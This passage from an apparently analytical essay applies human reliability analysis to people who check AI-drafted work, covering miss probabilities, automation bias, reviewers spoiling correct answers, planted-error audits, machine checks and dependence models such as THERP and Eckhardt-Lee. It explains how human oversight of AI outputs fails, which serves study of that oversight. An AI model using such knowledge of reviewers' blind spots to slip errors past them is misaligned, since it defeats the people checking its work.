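These figures may not apply to office work, and they could be either too high or too low for it. Between a fifth and a half of the AI's outputs in these experiments were wrong. Errors are much rarer in most real work, and the inspection studies suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. However, a bank analyst can catch an error by looking up the right debt figure in the accounts, whereas the participants had nowhere to look up the right classification of a heart sound.

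Reviewers miss some errors because they don't know the right answer, not because of automation bias. The radiologists misrated about a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestion was correct. Xu and colleagues also tested people without help on questions about a wide range of subjects. The model got 31 percent of the questions wrong, and the majority of people were right on only about 29 percent of those (8.9 percent of all questions). Such reviewers would need more knowledge or better sources, as well as more skepticism. These participants were not specialists, so experts would presumably do better.

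### Evidence without a miss probability

Many other studies show that reviewers miss errors, or that AI helps reviewers, but don't give a miss probability. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 percent accurate. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. This is strong evidence that bad advice does harm. But the error rate of about 38 percent with the biased model is not a miss probability, because it includes diagnoses that clinicians would have got wrong anyway and possibly some that the model got right.

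*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0 percent in relative terms, and cut review time by more than a quarter. The two accuracy figures imply that the error rate fell from about 12 percent to about 6 percent. Errors about the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off fell the most, by 62 percent. The AI helped people check documents it had not produced. The averages do not show how often people rejected the assistant's own mistakes.

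*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. In each case, any check had failed. Nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing, so we can't calculate the share they missed.

Surveys of users have the opposite problem, because they count the errors users found but not the ones they overlooked. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44 percent of the British general practitioners who used AI to write up consultations said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the notes. A doctor who reports few errors may have a good AI system or may not be reading carefully.

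Evidence from accounting and software is thinner. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) concludes that AI agents can complete substantial parts of an audit's working papers, but that a professional still has to review the result. It measures the quality of the agents' work but not of the review. For software, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics found more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did, but also reported some that did not exist. This comparison does not give a detection rate that an analyst could use.

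To calculate a miss probability, a firm needs to know about all the errors, including those its reviewers approved. Its archive of approved documents is therefore a poor reference for what is correct. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

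### Checks that spoil correct work

HRA's formula assumes that a check can only remove errors, but a reviewer can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If *p* is the probability of an error before the check, *m* is the miss probability and *s* is the probability that the check spoils correct work, then:

P(wrong after the check) = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

The second term can be large. Stein reports that in controlled studies where software acted as the check on clinicians' judgment, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of consultations. *s* is higher than this rate, because the rate is a share of all consultations, including those in which the clinician was wrong from the start.

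People who check an AI can do the same. In the first block of the heart sound experiment, the AI was right on nine of the ten sounds, but participants were right on only 81 percent. They averaged about 1.9 wrong answers each, and at most one of those could come from following the AI's single mistake. They therefore answered incorrectly on at least 9.5 percent of the sounds that the AI had classified correctly.

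The errors that reviewers introduce matter more as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer misses 30 percent of errors (*m*) and spoils 1 percent of correct memos (*s*). If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, the review cuts the error rate to about 2.5 percent. If only 0.5 percent are wrong, the review raises it to about 1.1 percent. The break-even point is a draft error rate of *s* / (1 − *m* + *s*), or 1.4 percent here. The review might still be worthwhile below that point if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it introduces.

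Broader evidence also suggests that adding a person does not always help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If the AI alone is better, a reviewer lowers the quality of its answers only by spoiling more of them than they correct. If the person alone is better, the loss could come from following the AI's bad advice. The results varied widely across experiments, and many experiments involved something other than reviewing a finished output, so the average does not reliably predict the effect in a particular pipeline.

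*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests recording the person's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both the useful corrections and the changes from right to wrong. A firm could do the same to find out what its reviewers contribute. If reviewers form no opinion before reading the draft, the firm could instead compare each draft with the approved memo, though someone would still have to establish which version was right.

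### Vigilance as the AI improves

The formula also treats the miss probability as constant. If a new model makes a fifth as many errors, the formula predicts that a fifth as many will get past the reviewer. Swain and Guttmann gave a reason to doubt this prediction. A checker who thinks the operator is reliable doesn't expect errors and often fails to see them, even when they are in plain view. A checker may take extra care with a novice. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system closely because it is usually right.

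Checking less can also be a reasonable choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who searches a draft for a single error. If the average time needed to find an error that is present is *κ*, the miss probability after *V* minutes of checking is:

*m* = e^(−*V*/*κ*)

Repairing an error takes *R* minutes if the reviewer finds it, and *c* minutes of other people's time later if the reviewer does not. To minimize total time, a reviewer should check only if the draft's error probability *q* is above the threshold *q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*). Above the threshold, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†).

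In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. The threshold is then about 0.85 percent. The table applies the model to three error rates.

| Error rate of drafts | Best checking time | Miss probability | Drafts still wrong after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.08 | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.42 | 0.85% |
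| 0.5% | None | 1 | 0.5% |

When the error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, the reviewer saves eight minutes, but the finished work contains as many errors as before. An analyst who measured the miss probability with the old model and applied it to the new one would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of five.

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they trust the AI too much. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes the rate is 1 percent. The reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute, and 8.5 percent of drafts are still wrong afterward. Lijo calculates a loss of 33.5 minutes per draft, including the effect of the missed errors. In this example, a reviewer who overestimated the error rate by a factor of ten would lose only seven minutes.

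Real reviewers may not behave this way. The result that better drafts leave the remaining error rate unchanged depends on the assumed search curve, and does not hold for other curves Lijo tried. The link between trust and missed errors is more robust. Lijo tested it with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. This is weak evidence about people, but Lijo also cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which business consultants received AI for a task just beyond the AI's abilities. They worked faster than consultants without AI and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or had little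 reason to check carefully in an experiment.

Reviewers are also slow to notice when an AI gets worse. In the heart sound experiment, only 12.5 percent of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI's reliability had declined, even though by the end it was wrong every time. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5 percent reported the decline. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A bank that relied on its analysts to report a faulty model update could therefore go a long time without learning of the fault.

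### Attempts to improve human checking

One proposed remedy, which psychologists call **cognitive forcing**, is to have reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced overreliance on AI. In the heart sound experiment, however, it did not improve performance. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the others.

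Participants' initial judgments remained about equally accurate throughout the experiment, but they abandoned some of the correct ones after seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence in themselves had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent may have led participants to doubt their own judgment instead of the AI's. A firm might make better use of independent judgments by sending every disagreement to a second reviewer, so that the first cannot simply give in. The experiment did not test this, and the second reviewer could be influenced too.

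Explanations have mixed results. Among the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people gained more from AI when it explained its output. This is a correlation between studies, and it compares people who had AI with people who did not, so the gain could come entirely from cases in which the AI was right. Jabbour and colleagues measured the effects of a standard model and a biased model separately. Explanations increased the standard model's benefit to accuracy from 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and still lowered it by 9.1 with them, and the difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right, but by only 5.3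 points where it was wrong, and the smaller increase was also not significant.

The type of explanation seems to matter. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the page with a borrower's debt figure lets an analyst check it in seconds, whereas a persuasive paragraph about the debt is not much help. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find an error also halves the share of drafts that are still wrong after review, provided the error rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile. *FinancialAuditBench* similarly notes that an AI's value to auditors depends on how easily they can review its work as well as on its accuracy.

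Making reviewers accountable can help, but a formal rule may not be enough. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable were less likely to follow wrong automated advice or to miss problems it had not flagged. Requiring them to follow procedures did not give the same protection. Swain and Guttmann saw something similar at a plant where technicians could lose pay for ignoring the written procedures but still used them only casually, often with the wrong page open. The problem diminished only after the procedures were rewritten to remove excess wording. For a bank, this suggests that a shorter, more usable review checklist could help more than another required signature.

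#### Planted errors

A firm can measure its miss probability by secretly adding errors to some of the outputs it sends to reviewers. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this to any executive who relies on human oversight, along with thresholds at which the AI must hand a decision to a person. The bank could change a debt figure in some drafts, delete a lease from others, and count how many of these errors its analysts correct. It would need a list of the changes so that it could reverse any the analysts missed before the drafts reached the credit committee.

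The bank would have to plant many errors to get a useful estimate. If analysts caught 40 out of 50, the estimated miss probability would be 0.20, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.34. A sample of that size would be enough to show that the analysts did better than the physicians who reviewed messages to patients, but not enough to distinguish between THERP's two figures for routine checks.

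Planting errors may also make analysts more alert than usual. If 1 percent of memos contain a real error and the bank adds errors to another 5 percent, analysts will find errors far more often than they normally do, and the measured miss probability could be too low for normal work. Planting fewer errors reduces this problem but makes the test longer. If the bank produces 1,000 memos a month and adds errors to 1 percent of them, it will need five months to plant 50.

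The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions. It is unknown how closely the planted errors matched those in real papers. A bank that planted only wrong figures would not learn how well its analysts notice missing information. People may not share the AI reviewers' weakness, however. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians who reviewed replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

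Planted errors may also improve checking. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them about such failures. Reviewers who know that some drafts contain planted errors have a similar reason to keep looking.

#### Choosing what to review

Reviewing fewer outputs would give people more time for each one, but the firm has to choose the right ones to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's outputs and 29.6 percent of the other's. A firm that compared the systems only by accuracy would miss this difference in how much review they need.

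### Checks by machine

Some checks don't depend on anyone's attention. Swain and Guttmann mention procedures in which step 5 is physically impossible until someone has done step 4. An operator who forgets step 4 will always discover the omission, so the miss probability for that error is zero. Software can similarly refuse to submit a credit memo while the debt field is empty. It can also recalculate every total and check that assets equal liabilities plus equity. Unlike an analyst's checks, these remain just as thorough after a thousand memos and as the AI improves.

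Such a check finds nearly all errors of one kind and none of another. The balance sheet test will catch a single misread figure, but not a loan listed as long-term debt when it is due next month, because the totals still agree. The average miss probability therefore depends on which errors the AI makes. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 drafts contain one error each, of which 60 are arithmetic errors that the check always catches and 40 are omissions that it never catches. The miss probability is 40/100, or 0.4. If a new model makes only 10 arithmetic errors but the same number of omissions, the miss probability rises to 40/50, or 0.8, even though the number of missed errors is still 40.

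Computer programs pose the same problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites work showing that simulation code can run without a fault and still solve the wrong equations. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives several examples of code that is wrong only because it breaks a convention of its field. One function divides an annual insurance premium by 365 when it should use the actual number of days in the period. Another charges a single tax rate when the law sets a different rate for each bracket. Nothing in the code reveals these mistakes. A test that states the correct rule will catch them, but the code will pass if the test's writer misunderstood the rule in the same way.

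A **proof checker**, the strictest kind of machine check, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Programmers use proof checkers to show that software meets a formal specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Unless the checker itself has a fault, the probability of it accepting an invalid proof is zero.

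But a proof can be correct and still prove the wrong statement. Suppose the bank wants a program that sorts its loans by size, and the specification requires only that each loan in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same loans as the input. Someone has to notice that this requirement is missing, and that person also has some probability of missing the error. The specification is usually much shorter than the program and its proof, so that person has less to read.

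Machine checks can also reject correct work. An expert audit cited in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that many of the tests in the scientific programming benchmark SciCode rejected correct solutions. The same paper cites a study in which AI reviewers almost always detected planted flaws in statistical scripts but also flagged 17 to 50 percent of the correct scripts. If 20 out of 1,000 scripts were flawed, a reviewer that caught all 20 and flagged 17 percent of the rest would raise 187 alarms, only 11 percent of them real. False alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. People who dismiss most alarms without looking will also dismiss some real ones, so an analyst cannot count an alarm as a recovered error without measuring how often people act on alarms.

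## Dependence between one step and the next

A second check is less useful when the second checker tends to miss the same errors as the first. Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere between full independence and complete dependence, and the NRC Handbook has a chapter on estimating the degree of dependence.

### Kinds of dependence

Two steps are independent if the error probability of one is the same whether the other succeeded or failed. Under **positive dependence**, failure at one step makes failure at the next more likely. Under **negative dependence**, failure at one step makes failure at the next less likely, as when someone who has just made a mistake takes extra care. Swain and Guttmann modeled only positive dependence because they thought negative dependence was rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant.

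The Handbook also distinguishes two sources of dependence. **Direct dependence** arises when the outcome of one step changes the conditions for the next, as when an error makes the next task harder or the operator anxious. **Common-cause dependence** arises when the same influence affects both steps, such as stress, poor skills or an expectation that everything is in order. Swain and Guttmann did not find this distinction very useful in practice, because a person's error mostly affects later work through that person's own reaction to it.

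Distinguishing direct dependence from common causes is more useful in a mixed pipeline because the remedies differ. Automation bias is a source of direct dependence, since the AI's answer changes how hard the reviewer looks, and hiding the answer at first might reduce that dependence. A blurred scan that misleads both the model and the analyst is a common cause, and only a better scan would help.

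R. G. Easterling, a statistician at Sandia, explained in an appendix to the chapter how to calculate the effect of common causes. The analyst lists the conditions *C*ᵢ under which the work may take place, finds the probability that both steps fail in each condition, and averages the results:

P(both fail) = Σ P(*C*ᵢ) × P(A fails | *C*ᵢ) × P(B fails | A fails, *C*ᵢ)

Suppose 90 percent of the bank's accounts are clear scans, on which the model makes an error 1 percent of the time and the analyst misses 10 percent of errors. The rest are poor scans, on which the model makes an error 20 percent of the time and the analyst misses 60 percent. The share of memos with an uncaught error is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 1.3 percent. Multiplying the average error rate (2.9 percent) by the average miss rate (15 percent) would give 0.4 percent, a third of the true figure.

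### The five levels

Swain and Guttmann considered data the best source of conditional error probabilities, but they rarely had such data. They therefore divided the range from independence to complete dependence into five levels, each with an equation for the probability that a step fails after the previous one has failed. In the table, *k* is the step's basic HEP, its error probability without regard to the previous step.

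| Level of dependence | Conditional HEP | If *k* = 0.1 | If *k* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations into one:

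Conditional HEP = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete.

Under low, moderate and high dependence, the conditional HEP cannot fall below 5, 14 and 50 percent respectively, however skilled the second person is. Working alone, an officer with a *k* of 0.001 errs a hundredth as often as one with a *k* of 0.1. But under high dependence, the better officer still misses 50 percent of the errors that the analyst missed, compared with 55 percent for the other. Training the officer would therefore achieve almost nothing in this model, while reducing dependence from high to low would cut the better officer's misses about tenfold.

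Dependence has an even larger effect on longer chains. The Handbook gives an example of three tasks with basic HEPs of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If they are independent, all three fail about 1.5 times in 100 million. With low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two, all three fail about 2.7 times in 100,000, nearly 1,800 times as often. The calculation includes only the influence of the immediately preceding task. This simplification is doubtful for a credit memo, because a wrong figure from extraction can mislead the officer as well as the analyst.

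An analyst should not apply these equations to a miss probability that already includes the influence of the earlier step. The primary care physicians who missed two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts were reading the drafts as they worked. Putting 0.67 into the equation for high dependence would give 0.84 and count the drafts' influence twice. The equations are more useful for a second reviewer, whose performance on the errors the first reviewer missed is usually unknown.

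### Choosing a level

The Handbook has no fixed rules for choosing among low, moderate and high dependence, but it describes what to look for. Dependence increases when tasks are close together in time or space, when they serve related functions, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. If two levels seem equally suitable, the Handbook recommends the higher one. At the bank, an officer who once held the analyst's job and reads the same memo an hour later would probably rate as highly dependent.

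For function, the operator's view is what matters. Some control rooms have paired switches that operators turn together, one with each hand. An operator who forgets one will forget the other, so dependence is complete for omissions. But if the switches turn in opposite directions, an operator can easily turn one the right way and the other the wrong way. The level of dependence can therefore differ between types of error in the same task.

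The Handbook illustrates the levels with a person preparing an income tax return:

- **Complete:** The taxpayer gives a tax preparation firm a false but believable record of expenses. The firm has no way to check it, so the error always gets through.
- **High:** The taxpayer does the return alone and checks the arithmetic at once by repeating the same calculations in the same order.
- **Low:** The taxpayer checks the arithmetic by adding each column from bottom to top instead of top to bottom. Some dependence remains, because a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 may mislead the taxpayer both times.
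- **Zero:** The taxpayer waits 24 hours and redoes the arithmetic without looking at the earlier work.

Waiting a day helps much less with errors of interpretation. A taxpayer who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it the same way again, so Swain and Guttmann would assume high or complete dependence. A firm whose preparers recheck their own returns the next morning should therefore expect them to find many arithmetic slips but few misreadings.

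Sometimes none of the levels fits. In one of the Handbook's examples, a technician has a 0.01 chance of incorrectly setting up the test equipment used to calibrate three instruments. The incorrect setup makes each instrument appear to need adjustment. The technician adjusts the first without suspicion. When the second also appears to need adjustment, nine times out of ten the technician becomes suspicious and rechecks the equipment. Otherwise the technician adjusts all three. The probability of getting all three wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Swain and Guttmann estimated the 0.1 directly because they trusted their own judgment of this situation more than their equations. A reviewer at the bank who corrects the same kind of error in two memos may similarly begin to suspect the extraction model.

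### Repeated inspection

The electronics inspectors in the experiment found 45 percent of the defects on the first inspection and about another 15 percent on each of the next two. Later inspections were much less effective, and after the sixth, the inspectors found essentially nothing more.

Three independent inspections, each with a 45 percent chance of finding any given defect, would have found 83 percent of the defects. The actual inspections found about 75 percent. The second inspection missed 40 of every 55 defects left by the first, or 73 percent. In Yang and Park's formula, this corresponds to an *a* of about 0.39, between moderate and high dependence. This may be partly because some defects are harder to see than others, and the first inspection had already caught the easier ones.

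Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks to work less well in a real plant, where the later checkers do not expect to find anything and may regard the job as make-work. For routine tasks, they recommend assuming that the second checker has a 0.5 probability of missing an error and that a third catches nothing more. If the first checker misses 10 percent of errors, two or more checkers together miss 5 percent, whereas three independent checkers, each missing 10 percent, would together miss 0.1 percent. By their rule, a third signature on the bank's memos would not make them more accurate.

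Repeated checks by the same person can be even less effective. The Handbook considers an inspector who walks through a plant every day without a checklist. If someone has left a valve in the wrong position, the inspector has a 10 percent chance of noticing the error on the first day, 5 percent on the second and 0.1 percent from the fifth day on, because the wrong position has begun to look normal. Over 30 days, the inspector has about a 20 percent chance of noticing it. If a different person inspected the plant each day, the chance would be 96 percent.

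These figures are estimates that draw on a laboratory study of how well people recognize words after a delay, not measurements of inspectors. But they suggest that a bank should rotate its reviewers when it sends the same borrower's accounts through the pipeline every quarter, because a reviewer who has accepted an omission twice may have come to see it as a normal part of the memo.

### Minimum values for combined failures

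Even when analysts account for dependence, multiplying several small HEPs can produce a result too low to be credible. Some analysts therefore set a minimum for the joint HEP, the probability that all the human failures in an accident sequence occur. The NRC's 2005 guide to good practices suggested a minimum of about 0.00001, because it is hard to rule out events such as an operator's heart attack. Later guides sometimes lowered this to 0.000001.

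In *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) think the NRC may have intended the minimum as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit. They see three reasons for having a minimum. First, without one, a sequence may get such a low probability that the software drops it and no reviewer sees it. Second, the quality of dependence analyses varies widely. Third, no method covers everything that can undermine a whole crew, such as a shared misunderstanding of the plant's condition or a series of distractions. They cite a review of 35 incidents at nuclear plants, most of which involved 6 to 12 small failures that mattered only in combination.

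However, a minimum can distort the results. Suppose two accident sequences each get the minimum of 0.00001, for a total of 0.00002. If the minimum represents a single cause that would defeat the crew in both sequences, such as one operator's heart attack, the correct total is 0.00001. A minimum also gives the same value to a sequence with two chances of recovery as to one with five, and the plant cannot use it to identify what to improve.

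Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the minimum out of the main calculation and adding it afterward as a test. The analyst can stop if the added risk would not change the decision. Otherwise, the analyst should examine the sequences responsible and describe in words what could defeat every safeguard at once. This seems a sensible compromise, especially since neither of the usual minimum values has a particular technical basis.

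A bank could use its own records to estimate the minimum share of memos that go out with an error. Suppose that on 1 working day in 200, a deadline leads both the analyst and the officer to approve every memo unread. If 2 percent of drafts contain an error, at least 1 memo in 10,000 will go out with one, however careful the two are on other days.

### The evidence for the percentages

The main objection to THERP's dependence levels is that they have no documented empirical basis. Swain and Guttmann chose 5, 15 and 50 percent because these gave believable answers. They had tried dividing the range into quarters, so that low dependence meant a conditional HEP of about 0.25. For two tasks with basic HEPs of 0.01, this raised the probability of a double failure from 0.0001 under zero dependence to 0.0025 under low dependence, which seemed too large a jump. A logarithmic scale made double failures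 look too rare. The Handbook calls the chosen percentages interim values, but analysts have used them for more than four decades.

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, add a mathematical objection. Suppose one event happens 70 percent of the time and another 4 percent of the time. Even if the rarer event happens only when the more common one does, it can accompany no more than 4 out of every 70 of those occasions, or 5.7 percent. THERP's equation for low dependence gives 8.8 percent, which is impossible. Herberger and Boring propose equations that stay within such limits and also allow for negative dependence. (Their published comparison mixes joint and conditional probabilities, but the objection still holds when both sides are conditional.)

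The objection holds only if the 4 percent is the overall rate of the rarer event, which would make THERP's result impossible. If the 4 percent is a basic HEP, there is no contradiction, because dependence raises the overall rate above the basic one. An office that measures how often its reviewers make errors in normal work gets an overall rate, so it should not use that figure as *k*.

Yang and Park's study is an attempt to replace the assumed percentages with measured ones. Student operators used a simplified simulator to raise a reactor's power from 2 to 50 percent. For pairs of steps in the procedure, the researchers counted the trials in which the earlier step failed (*w*) and those in which both failed (*m*), then calculated the degree of dependence:

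*a* = (*m* − *wk*) / [*w* × (1 − *k*)]

They give eight pairs as examples, with 12 to 16 trials each. The estimates range from 20 to 100 percent, so all are above THERP's moderate level. This is surprising because the steps came from a written procedure, and Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between such steps. But each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both steps failed. One of the 100 percent figures comes from a single participant who failed both steps.

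The estimates also depend on an assumption about *k*. Every step in the experiment might already reflect the influence of earlier ones, so the researchers could not measure a basic HEP. They instead used SPAR-H's starting rate of 0.001 for actions. That is probably far too low for these students, who failed the earlier steps in these pairs in 6 to 33 percent of trials. When *k* is too low, ordinary errors get counted as dependence. For one pair, Yang and Park estimate *a* at 53 percent, but the later step failed in a third of all trials. If *k* were one-third, *a* would be about 30 percent. The true value could lie between 30 and 53 percent, since the overall failure rate may include some dependence.

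Yang and Park also looked for conditions that predict dependence. It was weaker when the two steps used different areas of the display, belonged to different types of task or involved different types of error. It was stronger when the steps required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it are parts of one continuous job. If that result is confirmed, requiring different kinds of thinking for two steps will not be enough to make them independent. The six conditions together explained only 37 percent of the variation, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

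### Modeling the causes

An alternative to choosing a level is to work out how the first failure would make the second more likely. The NRC's recent method does this. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, first have the analyst check whether the two actions share a function or system, people, a location or a procedure, or happen close together in time. If they have none of these in common, the analyst treats them as independent. Otherwise, the analyst looks for three kinds of effect:

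- **Consequential:** The first failure changes the situation, for instance by leaving less time for the second action.
- **Cognitive:** The same misunderstanding affects both actions.
- **Resource-sharing:** Both actions need the same staff, tools or supplies, and there isn't enough for both.

Each effect that applies has a probability, *P*ᵈ, of causing the second action to fail. In the quick version of the method, the analyst combines these with the second action's own HEP, *P*₂:

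Dependent HEP = 1 − (1 − *P*₂) × Π(1 − *P*ᵈ)

Suppose the same analyst at the bank checks the extracted figures and later reviews the finished memo, with a basic miss probability of 0.1. If the analyst accepted a wrong debt figure during the check, they now have a mistaken picture of the borrower. This effect is given the method's highest value, 0.3. The earlier task has also left only two to three times as much time as the review needs, which is given a value of 0.01. The dependent HEP is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.38. If a colleague with plenty of time reviews the memo against the original accounts, neither effect applies and the HEP stays at 0.1.

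The causal method has no built-in floor of 5 percent. If a second action has an HEP of 0.001 and the only effect on it is slight mental fatigue, valued at 0.002, its adjusted HEP is about 0.003. THERP's low dependence level would give 0.051. The causal method also shows what to change, because each effect has its own remedy. But its values come from IDHEAS-ECA and describe nuclear operators, so its questions are easier to transfer to an office than its values.

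Kichline and colleagues assume complete dependence if both actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to discover the fault between the two actions. A bank would meet these conditions if its instructions wrongly said that leases never count as debt and everyone followed them. But a relevant success between two failures breaks the dependence. For example, an analyst who correctly recalculated the borrower's debt from the accounts would no longer have the wrong figure in mind.

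**Bayesian networks** represent causes in more detail. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, with probabilities that change as evidence comes in. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use one to connect human failures through shared PSFs. If *Z* is a shared PSF, such as stress, then:

P(B fails | A fails) = Σ P(B fails | *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z* | A fails)

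Failure at A can be evidence that conditions are bad, which makes failure at B more likely even if A's failure does not cause B's. The network can also represent a failure that makes conditions worse, for example by increasing stress.

Cheng and colleagues apply this to operators who have to open relief valves by hand after a plant loses power. Successful communication between the operators is mild evidence that their teamwork is good and their stress is low, so it lowers the probability that they then act on the wrong component from 0.000457 to 0.000447, or about 2 percent. Even this is an overestimate, because the calculation divides by 1 instead of the probability of successful communication, 0.987, as Bayes' rule requires. With the correct divisor, the probability of degraded teamwork falls from 0.438 to 0.436, not 0.430.

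A failure would be much stronger evidence. By Bayes' rule, the same table of probabilities implies that a miscommunication would raise the probability of high stress from 0.33 to 0.79. Communication usually succeeds even under stress, so we learn little about the operators' condition from a success. For the same reason, one correct memo is weak evidence that a reviewer is alert, but one obvious miss is a good reason to recheck the reviewer's other memos from that day.

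The methods differ in how much credit they give for an earlier success. THERP has separate equations for this case, and under high dependence a success halves the HEP of the next step. Kichline and colleagues give no credit, in line with current practice. In the network, the amount depends on the evidence, but the analyst has to supply a probability for every combination of conditions, and few offices have the data. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, Hamza finds that progress since THERP has been slow. He criticizes both dependence levels and existing networks for treating each human failure as a single unit, and proposes linking the specific ways people fail to detect, understand or decide.

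An office can test a suspected cause without building a network. The bank could plant similar errors in two equal sets of drafts, mark one set as approved by the analyst, and give both to its senior officer. If the officer missed 60 percent of the errors in the marked drafts and 40 percent in the unmarked ones, the mark would account for the difference. The bank could then hide the mark until the officer had finished reading. The analyst could also review the unmarked drafts separately. If the analyst and officer still missed the same errors more often than chance would predict, they would probably share a blind spot. Researchers can also look for shared blind spots in pairs of AI models.

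## When checkers share a model, a source or a blind spot

Two reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for almost anyone to see. This is common-cause dependence, with the difficulty of the case as the cause. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors in a set of credit memos. If their misses are unrelated, 1 percent get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 10 percent do.

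Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s while studying N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Its expected benefit depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

### The Eckhardt-Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this assumption fails whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams share only the specification. The proof also applies to reviewers. Let *θ*(*x*) be the difficulty of an error *x*, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses it. The miss probability, *p*, is then the average difficulty of all errors.

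Two reviewers picked at random miss any particular error independently, so both miss it with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all errors gives:

P(both miss) = average of *θ*² = *p*² + Var(*θ*)

The last step holds because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Variance is never negative, so the two reviewers together miss at least *p*² of the errors. They miss exactly that share only if every error is equally hard to find. The table shows three cases in which each reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors.

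| Difficulty of the errors | Variance | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% of reviewers miss each error | 0 | 1% |
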